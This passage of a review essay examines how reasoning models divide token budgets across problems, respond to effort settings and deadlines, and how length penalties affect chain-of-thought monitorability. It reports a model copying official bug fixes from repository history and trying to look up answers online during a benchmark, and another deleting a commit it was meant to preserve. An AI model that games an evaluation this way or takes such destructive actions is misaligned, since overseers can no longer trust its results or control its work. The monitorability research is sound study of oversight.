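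To account for difficulty, the researchers also had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, and divided the question's points by the tokens it used. Questions it got wrong scored zero. In ten-question exams, they compared the questions that models worked on with an equal number of the highest-scoring questions. The overlap was 59%, exactly what random choice would give. The overlap with the first questions in the exam was 76%. Models spent about a third of their tokens on questions they had got wrong when solving them separately. The scores are noisy because each comes from a single run, so even an excellent allocator would not have matched them perfectly. But noise doesn't explain why a question's position predicted the models' choices so much better than its score did.

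The cleanest evidence comes from changing the order of the questions. In some exams the easier questions were worth more, so a good solver should do them first wherever they appear. When the hard questions came first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to follow the printed order, and they scored 16 and 19 percentage points lower than on the same exams with the easy questions first. Interpreting this drop doesn't require estimating success curves, because the questions, values and budget were identical and a model can start with the last question for almost no extra tokens.

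The open models did better on this test, although Fan and colleagues conclude that models in general are insensitive to value. Their appendix gives the correlation between the order in which a model worked and the printed order. Here are the figures for hard-first exams, where only the point values differ between the first two columns:

| Model | Hard questions worth more | Easy questions worth more | Score change from hard-first order when easy questions are worth more |
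|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.75 | 0.71 | +2.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 0.82 | 0.34 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.22 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.12 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | −0.25 | +2.0 |

Four of the five models departed much further from the printed order when the valuable questions came last, and Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards. These models use point values to decide what to work on first, at least when the more valuable questions are also easier. They lost little or nothing from the unfavourable order. The models that failed were the larger DeepSeek-V4 models, which score higher overall.

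Telling models that questions differ in difficulty and that they should plan their token use had a limited effect. On twenty-question exams, the open models spread their tokens more evenly, and the share of questions they worked on rose from 40% to 54%. But their working order stayed almost as close to the printed order as before, and the correlation between effort and value fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

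The researchers also ran each question separately with an equal share of the budget. On five-question exams, models scored 2.6 points higher when they divided the budget themselves. On twenty-question exams, all seven models scored lower than with the equal split, by an average of 5 points. Separate prompts also remove any confusion between questions, so not all of that loss is due to allocation.

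### Contests compared with solo performance

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's score under a shared budget with its results on the same problems alone. The benchmark has 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. The main results cover six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with and without tools. The budget is either 20% or 80% of what the model uses on such contests without a limit.

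For the comparison, each model also attempted each problem separately at five budget levels, five times per level. An oracle then chose one level or none for each problem to maximise the expected number of right answers within the contest budget. With six options for each of six problems, there are only 46,656 combinations, so the researchers could check them all.

The oracle outscored the model in 71 of 72 comparisons. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools and the tighter budget, where both scored 4.46 out of 6. Without tools, the average difference was 1.16 right answers per contest. Some models came close to the oracle when they had tools. At the looser budget, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 fell short of its oracle by 3% in mathematics, 11% in programming and 4% in abstract reasoning.

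Long prompts don't seem to be the main reason for the shortfall. Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, and accuracy fell by just 1.1 percentage points on average.

Ten annotators read the transcripts and gave a main cause for each problem that the oracle chose but the model missed. These were the most common causes in the contests with tools:

| Model | Budget at 20% of normal use | Budget at 80% of normal use |
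|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Wrong format or unfinished answer (27%) | Stopped after partial progress (67%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Started too late (40%) | Started too late (43%) |
| GLM-5.2 | Spent the budget elsewhere (42%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| Hy-3 | Spent the budget elsewhere (95%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Spent the budget elsewhere (66%) | Stopped after partial progress (55%) |
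| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spent the budget elsewhere (59%) | Four causes, 25% each |

In one contest, DeepSeek-V4-Chat, which the researchers tested in addition to the six main models, had ten actions for six programming problems. It used all ten on one problem, writing, repairing and testing a program that was still wrong at the end, and never opened the other five. The oracle would have given two actions each to four of those five. The problem the model worked on was one of the easy ones, so there may have been good reason to expect success at every step.

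The budgets explain part of this pattern. When models have tools, the budget limits actions such as running code but not written reasoning. In mathematics, the tighter budget allowed one to three actions across six problems, so most problems were bound to get none, and "spent the budget elsewhere" is almost unavoidable as a cause.

The contests without tools do limit tokens, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5's tighter budget for six abstract reasoning problems was 36 tokens, hardly enough to output the answers. The other four models provide more useful evidence about how reasoning models allocate effort. Their oracles got 0.16 to 2.49 more answers right per contest than the models did.

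*R³-Bench* also includes an equal split but reports the result inconsistently. According to the abstract, an equal split beat three of the six models at the looser budget without tools. The results section lists four: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The tables omit the equal-split scores, so readers can't use them to check which count is right.

Neither count would prove much, because the researchers didn't run the models with equal shares. They counted a problem as solved if any of its 25 solo runs had succeeded with at most a sixth of the contest budget. If a model has a 10% chance of doing this on each run, it will do it at least once in 25 runs 93% of the time. The equal split in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* is better evidence, since the models ran under it.

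### Why the oracle sets too high a standard

The oracle is given the model's solve rate on each problem at each budget before any tokens are spent. A model has to estimate these rates or use part of the budget to find them out. Suppose two problems look alike, but one takes five thousand tokens to solve and the other is beyond the model. With five thousand tokens to spend across both, the oracle always scores 1, while a model that can't tell the problems apart scores at most 0.5 on average, however well it plans. As with the perfect stopping rule, the part of the gap that comes from missing information doesn't count against the model.

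Luck also inflates the oracle's score, as in Guan and colleagues' truncation experiments, because the oracle picks the highest of several measured success rates and each rate rests on only five runs. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 50% at each of two budget levels, the higher of the two measured rates averages 62%. Six such problems would give the oracle about 0.7 extra right answers per contest even if its allocation were no better. The effect is smaller for problems that a model nearly always or almost never solves, but 0.7 is large compared with the average difference of 1.16. The oracle can also miss good splits that fall between its five levels, which would lower its score. Wang and colleagues describe the difference as a diagnostic of possible improvement, not a score that a model could be sure of reaching.

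A fairer standard would be the best score possible with the model's own information. Before each contest, an experimenter could ask the model to estimate its chance of solving each problem at several budgets, and then compute the best split from those estimates. If the model scored lower than that split would, it would be allocating effort poorly given its own estimates. If it matched that score but fell short of the oracle's, the shortfall would come from inaccurate estimates.

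The comparison behind the claim that general ability doesn't predict the size of the shortfall included only five models, too few to show that ability doesn't matter. The researchers compared the shortfall with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks. With five models, a rank correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two orderings match perfectly or are exactly reversed. The average correlation was −0.29, which means that more capable models tended to have slightly smaller shortfalls, and in programming with tools the correlations were −0.8 and −0.9.

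### Rules, plans and training

Wang and colleagues tried to improve allocation with two outside rules, which they tested on three models with tools at the tighter budget. The first rule made the model try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. The second added a limit on rechecking an unchanged answer after the model had tried all six problems. At least one of the rules beat the model's own allocation in six of nine combinations of model and field. Rules with no effect would also produce six on average, because one of the two rules would rank first among three equally good options two-thirds of the time.

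The effect on programming looks real, since both rules raised the scores of all three models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 right answers to 4.10 under the first rule. The paper explains that running code gives informative feedback, so a quick attempt at each problem shows where more work will help. Results in mathematics and abstract reasoning were mixed. The budgets there were two or three actions, so the model could never try all six problems and the limit on rechecking never applied. The differences between the two rules in these fields, up to 0.4 right answers, must therefore come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

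*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tests planning separately from solving. It had 20 models commit in advance to a list of problems, an order and a number of tokens for each, then scored the plans against records of the same models attempting the problems one at a time. In the lenient version, each listed problem uses the tokens it took in the record, so only the choice and order of problems matter. In the strict version, a problem counts only if the plan gave it at least that many tokens, and its full allotment is deducted from the budget either way. Scores fell substantially under the strict version, so the models were worse at estimating how many tokens a problem needs than at choosing problems. Any planner's score would drop somewhat, because token use varies between attempts and the record holds only one attempt per problem.

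Training can greatly improve allocation. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no previous reasoning training. They gave it three problems at a time, usually with the hardest early, and one token limit for all three. The model first learned to predict which broad band of token counts each problem would fall into, and to skip problems it kept failing. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers when the predicted band was also correct. With 512 tokens for three problems, the model's score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3.

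Much of that gain would have appeared without better allocation. When the problems ran from easy to hard, so that working in order was a good plan, training still raised the score from 0.55 to 1.08. But the order mattered far less after training. The unfavourable order reduced the original model's score by 73% and the trained model's by 14%.

The explicit predictions contributed less than the rest of the training. A version trained in two stages without them reached 0.68 at 512 tokens. At 1,024 tokens it reached 1.19, slightly better than the full method's 1.12.

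Bounded optimality gives a plausible reason why training under a shared budget helps. Reasoning models have mostly trained on one problem at a time, where a model loses nothing by working until it has an answer, because no other problem needs the tokens. The DeepSeek-V4 models' loss in hard-first exams is therefore compatible with bounded optimality for their training objective. But it is evidence against the stronger idea that training on single problems teaches a model to weigh the value of each token in general. The habit of working on each problem in order until it has an answer could also matter when a model has to review a long queue of other systems' work.

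## Effort settings, stakes and deadlines

A single problem allows a cleaner test than a budget shared across problems, because a user can change the price of tokens or the value of the answer while holding everything else fixed. In the worked example, cutting the token price to a tenth or making the answer ten times as valuable raises the optimal effort by 2.3τ thousand tokens, where τ is the problem's difficulty.

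| Difficulty τ | Best effort at a price of 0.01 (thousand tokens) | Best effort at a price of 0.001 (thousand tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 23 | 46 | 2.0 |
| 37 | 37 | 122 | 3.3 |

The ratio grows with difficulty. It would be the same in every row if the model just wrote more whenever a user asked for more, and it would be 1 if the model ignored the change.

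### What an effort setting controls

Most users can't set a per-token penalty, but they can choose an effort setting. OpenAI describes its setting as guidance to the model on how much to think, with values from none to max depending on the model. Anthropic describes its setting as controlling how many tokens Claude uses in a response. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, at low effort Claude skips thinking for simple tasks, at high (the default) it almost always thinks, and at max it always thinks, with no constraint on depth. AWS's guide to the same models, *Adaptive thinking*, calls the setting soft guidance. On some of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, thinking is always on and Anthropic no longer accepts a manual token budget, so effort is the user's main remaining control.

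None of these descriptions gives a number of tokens or a token price. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also implement the settings differently. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. DeepSeek trained separate specialists with different length penalties and distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget set for each problem. Only Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, was trained with a continuous effort value tied to a per-token penalty, which is close to the token price in the theory. For the other models, the theory predicts how effort should respond only if we assume that a higher setting represents a lower token price or a more valuable answer.

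### Spending on tasks that low effort already solves

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open models mentioned above from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines. They used 30 AIME problems, the 198 GPQA science questions, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. In the last two benchmarks, the model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many calls. They left out GPT-5.6's max setting because of its price, so the highest setting tested for those models was xhigh.

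To separate waste from useful work, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the difference was typically smaller. For GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship version, the mean cost at xhigh was 2.5 times the cost at low on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-Bench Pro it was 4.5 times as high, rising from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Part of a rise like this comes from longer histories, because every call is billed for the whole history of the agent's work. But on SWE-Bench Pro, charges for text the model produced rose faster than the total, from about $0.10 to $0.64.

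These increases are hard to explain as a response to cheaper tokens. If low effort already gives a 90% chance of success, then under the worked example's success curve, using k times as many tokens is optimal only if the token price falls by a factor of 10^(k − 1). Tokens would have to become about 32 times cheaper to explain a 2.5-fold rise, and about 3,500 times cheaper to explain a 4.5-fold rise. The price would have to fall even further if low effort succeeds more than 90% of the time, as it probably does on tasks solved at every setting.

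Sun and colleagues conclude that the effort setting works more like a fixed multiplier than a budget adjusted to the task. Their results give some support to the claim that the setting doesn't adjust to the task, but the multiplier wasn't fixed, since it differed between benchmarks for the same model. To show that the multiplier doesn't depend on difficulty, they would also need to measure it on tasks that low effort usually fails, where the theory predicts a larger one. Long thinking on easy tasks isn't necessarily a failure of the models, because a user who picks xhigh has asked for a lot of thinking, and Anthropic's description of its top settings doesn't promise that easy tasks will still get little.

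Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest of the three versions, averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning. A little reasoning before each action evidently reduced the number of actions needed. Counting only reasoning tokens would have made the no-reasoning setting look cheaper.

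### Reversals and changes of strategy

Higher effort settings usually raised accuracy. On AIME, GPT-5.6-luna went from 75.7% at low to 96.7% at xhigh. But models also failed some tasks at a higher setting that they had solved at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 tasks at high and 73 at xhigh, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five new ones.

Chance alone could produce these reversals. Each agentic task ran only once per setting. If a model solved each of thirty tasks half the time at either setting, switching settings would on average produce seven or eight losses and about as many gains. Sun and colleagues checked their result on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four recorded runs at each setting, and found that reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance. Reversals can still affect users who get only one run, but they are not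 evidence that extra effort made any particular task harder.

The change in the models' behavior at higher settings is much clearer. In SWE-Bench Pro, the model has to fix a bug in a real code repository, and the original version left the official fix in the repository's history. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to look up the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

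With the history available, the model solved 61.4% of tasks at low effort and 77.3% at xhigh. Without it, the model solved 59.1% at both settings. Anyone measuring success only in the original environment would have attributed the gain of 16 percentage points to further reasoning, when it may have come entirely from copying. With 44 tasks the margins of error are wide, so further reasoning could still have a moderate benefit. But an effort setting can evidently change a model's method as well as how long it works, and a theory that treats effort as a single quantity does not account for this.

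Models also checked their work more at higher settings. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose only from 4.3 to 5.5. The extra checks went mostly to work that was already right, much as QwQ rechecked easy sums more often than hard problems. Some of the extra checks also missed important errors. In one task, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort than at its lower setting, but it also rewrote a repository's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to preserve.

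### Starting low and escalating

Sun and colleagues first tested whether models could choose the best setting for each task. Each model read the task and picked the lowest setting that it believed would succeed. These choices were not consistently better than random ones. The models may lack the information to judge difficulty in advance, but the test also put them at a disadvantage, because they chose at low effort and without seeing their own success rates or costs at each setting.

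The researchers then tried a rule they call naïve laddering, in which the model starts at its lowest reasoning setting and retries at the highest only if the first attempt fails an outside check. Compared with always using the highest setting, the median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and its cost fell by 17.4%, but four of the eight models cost more under the rule, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose cost rose by 88%.

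A little algebra explains when the rule saves money. If an attempt costs k_L at low effort and k_H at high, and low effort succeeds with probability p, laddering costs k_L + (1 − p)·k_H on average. This is less than k_H when

k_L / k_H < p

so with a low setting at a quarter of the price, the rule saves money if low effort solves more than a quarter of the tasks. In practice the threshold is higher, because the tasks that low effort fails tend to be expensive at high effort too.

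The claim that laddering matched or beat the highest setting in every case is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers reconstructed the results from recorded runs and counted a task as solved if either attempt succeeded, so laddering could not have scored lower. It also gets two attempts where the fixed setting gets one. Their control on DeepSWE is more informative, because it gives every policy two attempts. The last two columns below work out how much a solved task must be worth before the more expensive policy pays for itself:

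| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high | Value at which escalating beats staying low | Value at which starting high beats escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) | $0.51 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) | $3.60 | $9.30 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) | $12 | $73 |
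| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) | $47 | $127 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) | $15 | $16 |

GLM-5.2's two settings here are high and max. Many software repairs are worth more than $73, and for those a user of GPT-5.6-sol should start at the high setting. Laddering is best for tasks of intermediate value, which are worth solving only up to a certain cost.

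Sun and colleagues also add the user's waiting time to the price of tokens, valuing it at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. For the repairs that GPT-5.6-sol always solved, this raises the cost at xhigh from $1.24 to $4.62. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, which is often false, but counting even a fraction of that time would substantially raise the effective price of tokens.

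Laddering resembles the thinker in the worked example who recognises a right answer on sight and so never rechecks it, which accounts for most of the saving. But laddering relies on an outside check to identify right answers, so the result doesn't show that models can tell for themselves when low effort was enough. Many real tasks have no such check.

### A setting that changed almost nothing

In May 2026, Hu and Wang reached nearly the opposite conclusion about effort settings. The three settings hardly changed how much their two gpt-oss models wrote on arithmetic. They also made little difference on four other tasks from de Varda and colleagues' study, compared with the differences between tasks. The average correlation with human times, rescaled to make correlations easier to compare, was 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 at the three settings.

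Hu and Wang infer that training fixes how a model distributes its effort and that the setting only caps that effort. But they warn in their methods section that a constant match means little if the setting doesn't change trace length. By that standard, the manipulation failed on arithmetic and was weak elsewhere. Their tests were also inconclusive, with Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43, where a value below one-third would have been moderate evidence for no effect.

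Even an effort setting that worked perfectly might have left the correlation unchanged, because this study, like the distillation study, used the logarithms of token counts. Making every trace five times as long would not have changed the correlation. We therefore can't tell from a constant correlation whether the setting caps trace length or multiplies it.

The ceiling explanation also fits gpt-oss poorly. The effort setting is a keyword these models learned to respond to, not a cap that cuts the reasoning off, so a working keyword should have lengthened at least some traces considerably. A fault in passing the setting to the model could explain the flat results, since Hu and Wang don't describe how it reached the prompt. Easy tasks could also explain the results. The tasks were so easy that Vankov and colleagues could remove gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on most of them without hurting accuracy.

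If the setting did reach the model, the flat result on arithmetic is closer to bounded optimality than the increases Sun and colleagues measured. In the table at the start of this section, dividing the per-token penalty by ten lengthens the trace by only a third when τ is 0.1, and the ratio of the two trace lengths gets closer to 1 as problems get easier. A model that treated the setting as a per-token penalty should barely react on simple sums but react strongly on hard problems, and these tasks contained hardly any hard problems. Repeating the experiment with AIME problems alongside the sums would show whether the ratio grows with difficulty.

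### Deadlines

Under a deadline, by contrast, delay may matter very little until a certain moment, after which the answer is worthless. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studies this with simulated decisions for an automated laboratory, where a model reads noisy measurements of a sample and decides whether to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 1 and rejecting earns 0, apart from a tiny charge for removal. A sample's hidden state has 42 equally likely values, so a short program can compute the exact probability p that the sample is good. Accepting is worth 2p − 1 on average, and the best decision is to accept whenever p is above one half.

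Because the best decision is known, the researchers could measure regret, the expected value lost by choosing something else. Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average regret of 0.268 when it answered directly and 0.057 when it thought first at low effort. Medium and high effort did not detectably reduce regret further on the same 1,200 samples, and the confidence intervals rule out changes much larger than 0.02. High effort cost about 36% more per decision than low, so if it doesn't reduce regret further, low effort is the better choice at any positive price.

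Thinking helped mostly by reducing one kind of mistake. The model could also ask for more measurements, although the timings in the prompt implied that none would fit. When it answered directly, it often asked to continue when it should have accepted, which accounted for 0.189 of its regret. Thinking first cut that to 0.043. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 already had a regret of 0.062 without thinking, and the researchers detected no improvement when it did think. The value of computation would predict this, since a model whose first answer is nearly always good has little to gain from thinking.

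When there is a deadline, the system rejects any sample whose answer arrives late. Barazandeh and colleagues collected answers to 1,200 new samples under a 60-second limit, then calculated what would have happened under a 2.1-second limit. About 45% of Haiku's thinking answers would have arrived in time. Compared with rejecting every sample, those answers were worth 0.051 on average, while the late ones were worth 0.251, about five times as much. In a repeat on 300 new samples, late answers were worth about three times as much as on-time ones.

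This matters to anyone who estimates the value of thinking from averages. Multiplying the share of punctual answers by the average value of all answers gives 0.4525 × 0.1605 = 0.073. The answers that arrived in time delivered only 0.023. When every answer is valid, the error is

q(1 − q)(v_late − v_on time)

where q is the punctual share and the two v's are the average values of late and punctual answers. A planner who used the averages would have preferred thinking to answering directly, which delivered 0.048. That ranking didn't hold in the repeat, where thinking delivered slightly more, but the overestimate did.

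When Haiku could decide how much to think, 96% of its on-time answers used no thinking tokens. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.53, measured against rejecting the sample rather than against what the model would have answered without thinking. The pattern may therefore not mean that Haiku thinks longest where thinking is most useful, since accepting a plainly good sample scores highly however the model reached that decision. Both modes answered the same samples, so comparing their answers sample by sample, sorted by thinking length, would give a better estimate of how much the extra tokens helped.

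The best amount of thinking also depends on how long a user can wait. In a smaller study, the researchers tried several models on 480 decisions. A third were easy, a third were hard, and a third were decisions on which two simple rules disagreed. The table gives the average value delivered by each deadline. A perfect decision-maker would have earned 0.476.

| Model and mode | 2.1 seconds | 4 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
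|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, direct | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Sonnet 5.5, direct | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 |

Opus allocated its time sensibly when it had plenty. Its median response time was 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones, and it got 88% of the hard ones right. Under a 2.1-second deadline, the same policy was almost useless, and a boundedly optimal model given the deadline would have answered sooner.

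Barazandeh and colleagues tested whether telling the models the real deadline helped. They put it in the prompt for half of these decisions and compared the results with those from the 60-second prompt. With a 2.1-second deadline, the delivered value rose by 0.012 for Haiku and 0.019 for Opus, and both intervals include zero. Opus would have needed a rise of about 0.4 to recover what it lost to lateness, but the top of its interval is only 0.043.

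The models lacked information they needed to adapt to the deadline. The original prompt, which the researchers adapted for this comparison, didn't explain what would happen to a late answer. A language model also has no clock, so it can't easily convert seconds into tokens, and its speed varies. When the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the speed of each thinking answer fell from 36 to 17 tokens per second. With a 45-second deadline and an unchanged prompt, the room for an answer shrank from roughly 1,500 tokens to 600, and the share of answers finished on time fell from 79% to 1%. A model could adapt to this change only if it were told how many tokens it had left.

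A system with a deadline can benefit from having an answer ready early, as Russell and Subramanian's agent does by keeping the best result so far. Barazandeh and colleagues imitated this by requesting a direct answer and a thinking answer at the same time, and using the thinking answer only if it arrived before the deadline. On recorded answers, this gained 0.008 on average over the better of the two modes, at 1.8 times the cost of thinking alone. A live trial didn't settle whether the gain was real.

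### A test that needs no knowledge of costs

Every comparison so far has needed an estimate of the penalty for using each token. In 2015, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published a test that doesn't need one. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) restates the test and applies it to several experiments on people.

Suppose that a right answer earns v₁ in one condition and v₂ in another, and that a thinker reaches accuracies a₁ and a₂. Let K₁ and K₂ be the unknown costs of the effort behind them. If the thinker chose well, it could not have gained by using the other condition's effort:

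v₁a₁ − K₁ ≥ v₁a₂ − K₂

v₂a₂ − K₂ ≥ v₂a₁ − K₁

Adding the two lines makes the costs cancel and leaves

(v₂ − v₁)(a₂ − a₁) ≥ 0

so accuracy must not fall when the reward rises. In one of the experiments, people saw 100 balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A right answer gave them a 5, 40, 70 or 95% chance of a cash prize. They were right 67, 71, 72 and 75% of the time, so they passed.

A model that is right 80% of the time at a reward of 1 and 78% of the time at a reward of 10 fails the test, because 9 × (−0.02) = −0.18 is negative. Swapping its two levels of effort would gain 0.20 at the high reward, lose 0.02 at the low one and leave the total cost unchanged. Its allocation is therefore not optimal whatever the cost of thinking, provided that a given effort costs the same in both conditions. With separate questions in each condition, however, a two-point drop is statistically significant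 only with about 3,200 questions at each reward.

Passing the test proves much less. A model that doesn't respond to the reward has the same accuracy in both conditions, so the product is zero and it passes. The test also doesn't measure token use, so a model that uses 42 times as many tokens for the same accuracy passes too. The test is even weaker if the analyst doesn't know what the thinker values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that a thinker that is indifferent between all outcomes and faces no penalty for acquiring information satisfies the conditions trivially. This is a problem when testing language models, because a prompt that offers ten points doesn't guarantee that the model values points.

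Caplin and colleagues add a stricter condition, which applies to a thinker that has a fixed capacity and always uses all of it. The reward can't affect how well such a thinker thinks, and in simple tasks like counting balls its accuracy must be the same at every reward. People clearly violated this condition when judging the number of balls or the most frequent shape, where they did better when more was at stake. They showed no clear violation when judging angles, perhaps because trying harder doesn't help much there. A thinker that satisfies Caplin and Dean's condition but violates the stricter one has raised its accuracy in response to the reward, which would count in favour of bounded optimality.

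If we treat a higher effort setting as a higher reward, the effort-setting results provide a rough version of the test. Most of the models Sun and colleagues tested pass it on AIME, because their accuracy rises with the setting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 97.3% at high to 95.3% at max, and GLM-5.2 fell from 54.5% to 43.2% on the corrected software repairs. The first drop is within the margin of error and the second is five tasks out of 44, so neither is convincing evidence of a failure.

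*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) adapts Caplin and Dean's conditions to agents built on language models. It is unclear whether anyone has applied them to reasoning models, or varied the stated stakes of a single question and measured the model's effort. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because the traces of Kleinman and colleagues' model did not vary with the points a question was worth in training with a small token penalty, and point values had little effect on effort in exams.

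An experiment on stakes would be cheap to run. The prompt would state a reward for a right answer and a price per token, and the experimenter would record accuracy and trace length. The questions have to be hard enough to leave room for accuracy to improve. In the worked example, raising the reward from 1 to 10 increases accuracy from 90% to 99% on the harder question (τ = 10), but only from 99% to 99.9% on the easier one (τ = 1). Trace length should rise by 23 thousand tokens on the harder question and 2.3 thousand on the easier one.

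A longer trace at higher stakes could still be a habit learned from people, who write more carefully about things they call important. The experimenter can check by raising the reward and the token price together. If both rise tenfold, their ratio stays the same, and a boundedly optimal model should still use 23 thousand tokens on the harder question. A model that has only learned to write more when the stakes sound high would use more.

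## Forecasting behaviour that matters for oversight

People who oversee AI systems have to decide in advance how far to rely on a model's written reasoning, how many tokens to allow in a safety test and how much work to hand over at once. Bounded optimality can help with these decisions only if its forecasts are right in cases where they would be wrong under a simpler rule, such as expecting a model to behave as it did last time.

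### Which reasoning disappears first

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. The overseer is often another language model, called a monitor, that reads the reasoning trace and flags signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons this can work. On some tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down because the network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it must write out an intermediate result and read it back. On other tasks, it doesn't need to write its reasoning down but tends to anyway. They warn that a penalty on length might weaken this tendency and lead a model to skip important steps.

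Bounded optimality similarly predicts that a penalty on tokens will remove reasoning first from tasks that a model can do without it. Some well-known tests consist of such tasks. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models without a reasoning phase kept 68–95% accuracy on general-knowledge and science questions when they could write only 32 tokens.

The same logic applies to single sentences. Suppose a user's opinion sways an answer, and mentioning this in the trace would take 20 tokens. At 0.01 per thousand tokens, the penalty would be only 0.0002. But if the mention does nothing to improve the answer, an optimal model leaves it out, however long the rest of the trace is.

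In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues trained three open reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition problems, using three kinds of length pressure. ThinkPrune cuts responses off at a fixed limit. L1 states a target length in the prompt. GLP rewards right answers for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. The L1 models ran at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes five settings per model across the three methods.

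The measure of monitorability is adapted from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The experimenter adds something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, and a monitor that sees only the trace has to detect the influence. The score is roughly the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81.

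In one test, the prompt revealed the views of a user who wanted advice. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. In the other test, each of 150 medical questions included a sentence supporting a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. Scores mostly fell by 0.1 or less, but at L1's 512-token target they fell by more than 0.2 in all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3-4B. Traces from heavily compressed models often left out the planted sentence or mentioned it only as agreeing with a clinical argument.

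The strict forecast that any per-token penalty, however small, would remove an admission did not hold. One sentence may affect the reward too little for training to remove it, or summarising the user's views may help the model write its answer. The results better fit a simpler rule, that traces stay about as monitorable as before until training shortens them drastically. Absolute length predicted monitorability poorly. At the lowest target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83. However, L1 also penalises traces for falling short of the target, so its results don't show what a plain per-token penalty would do.

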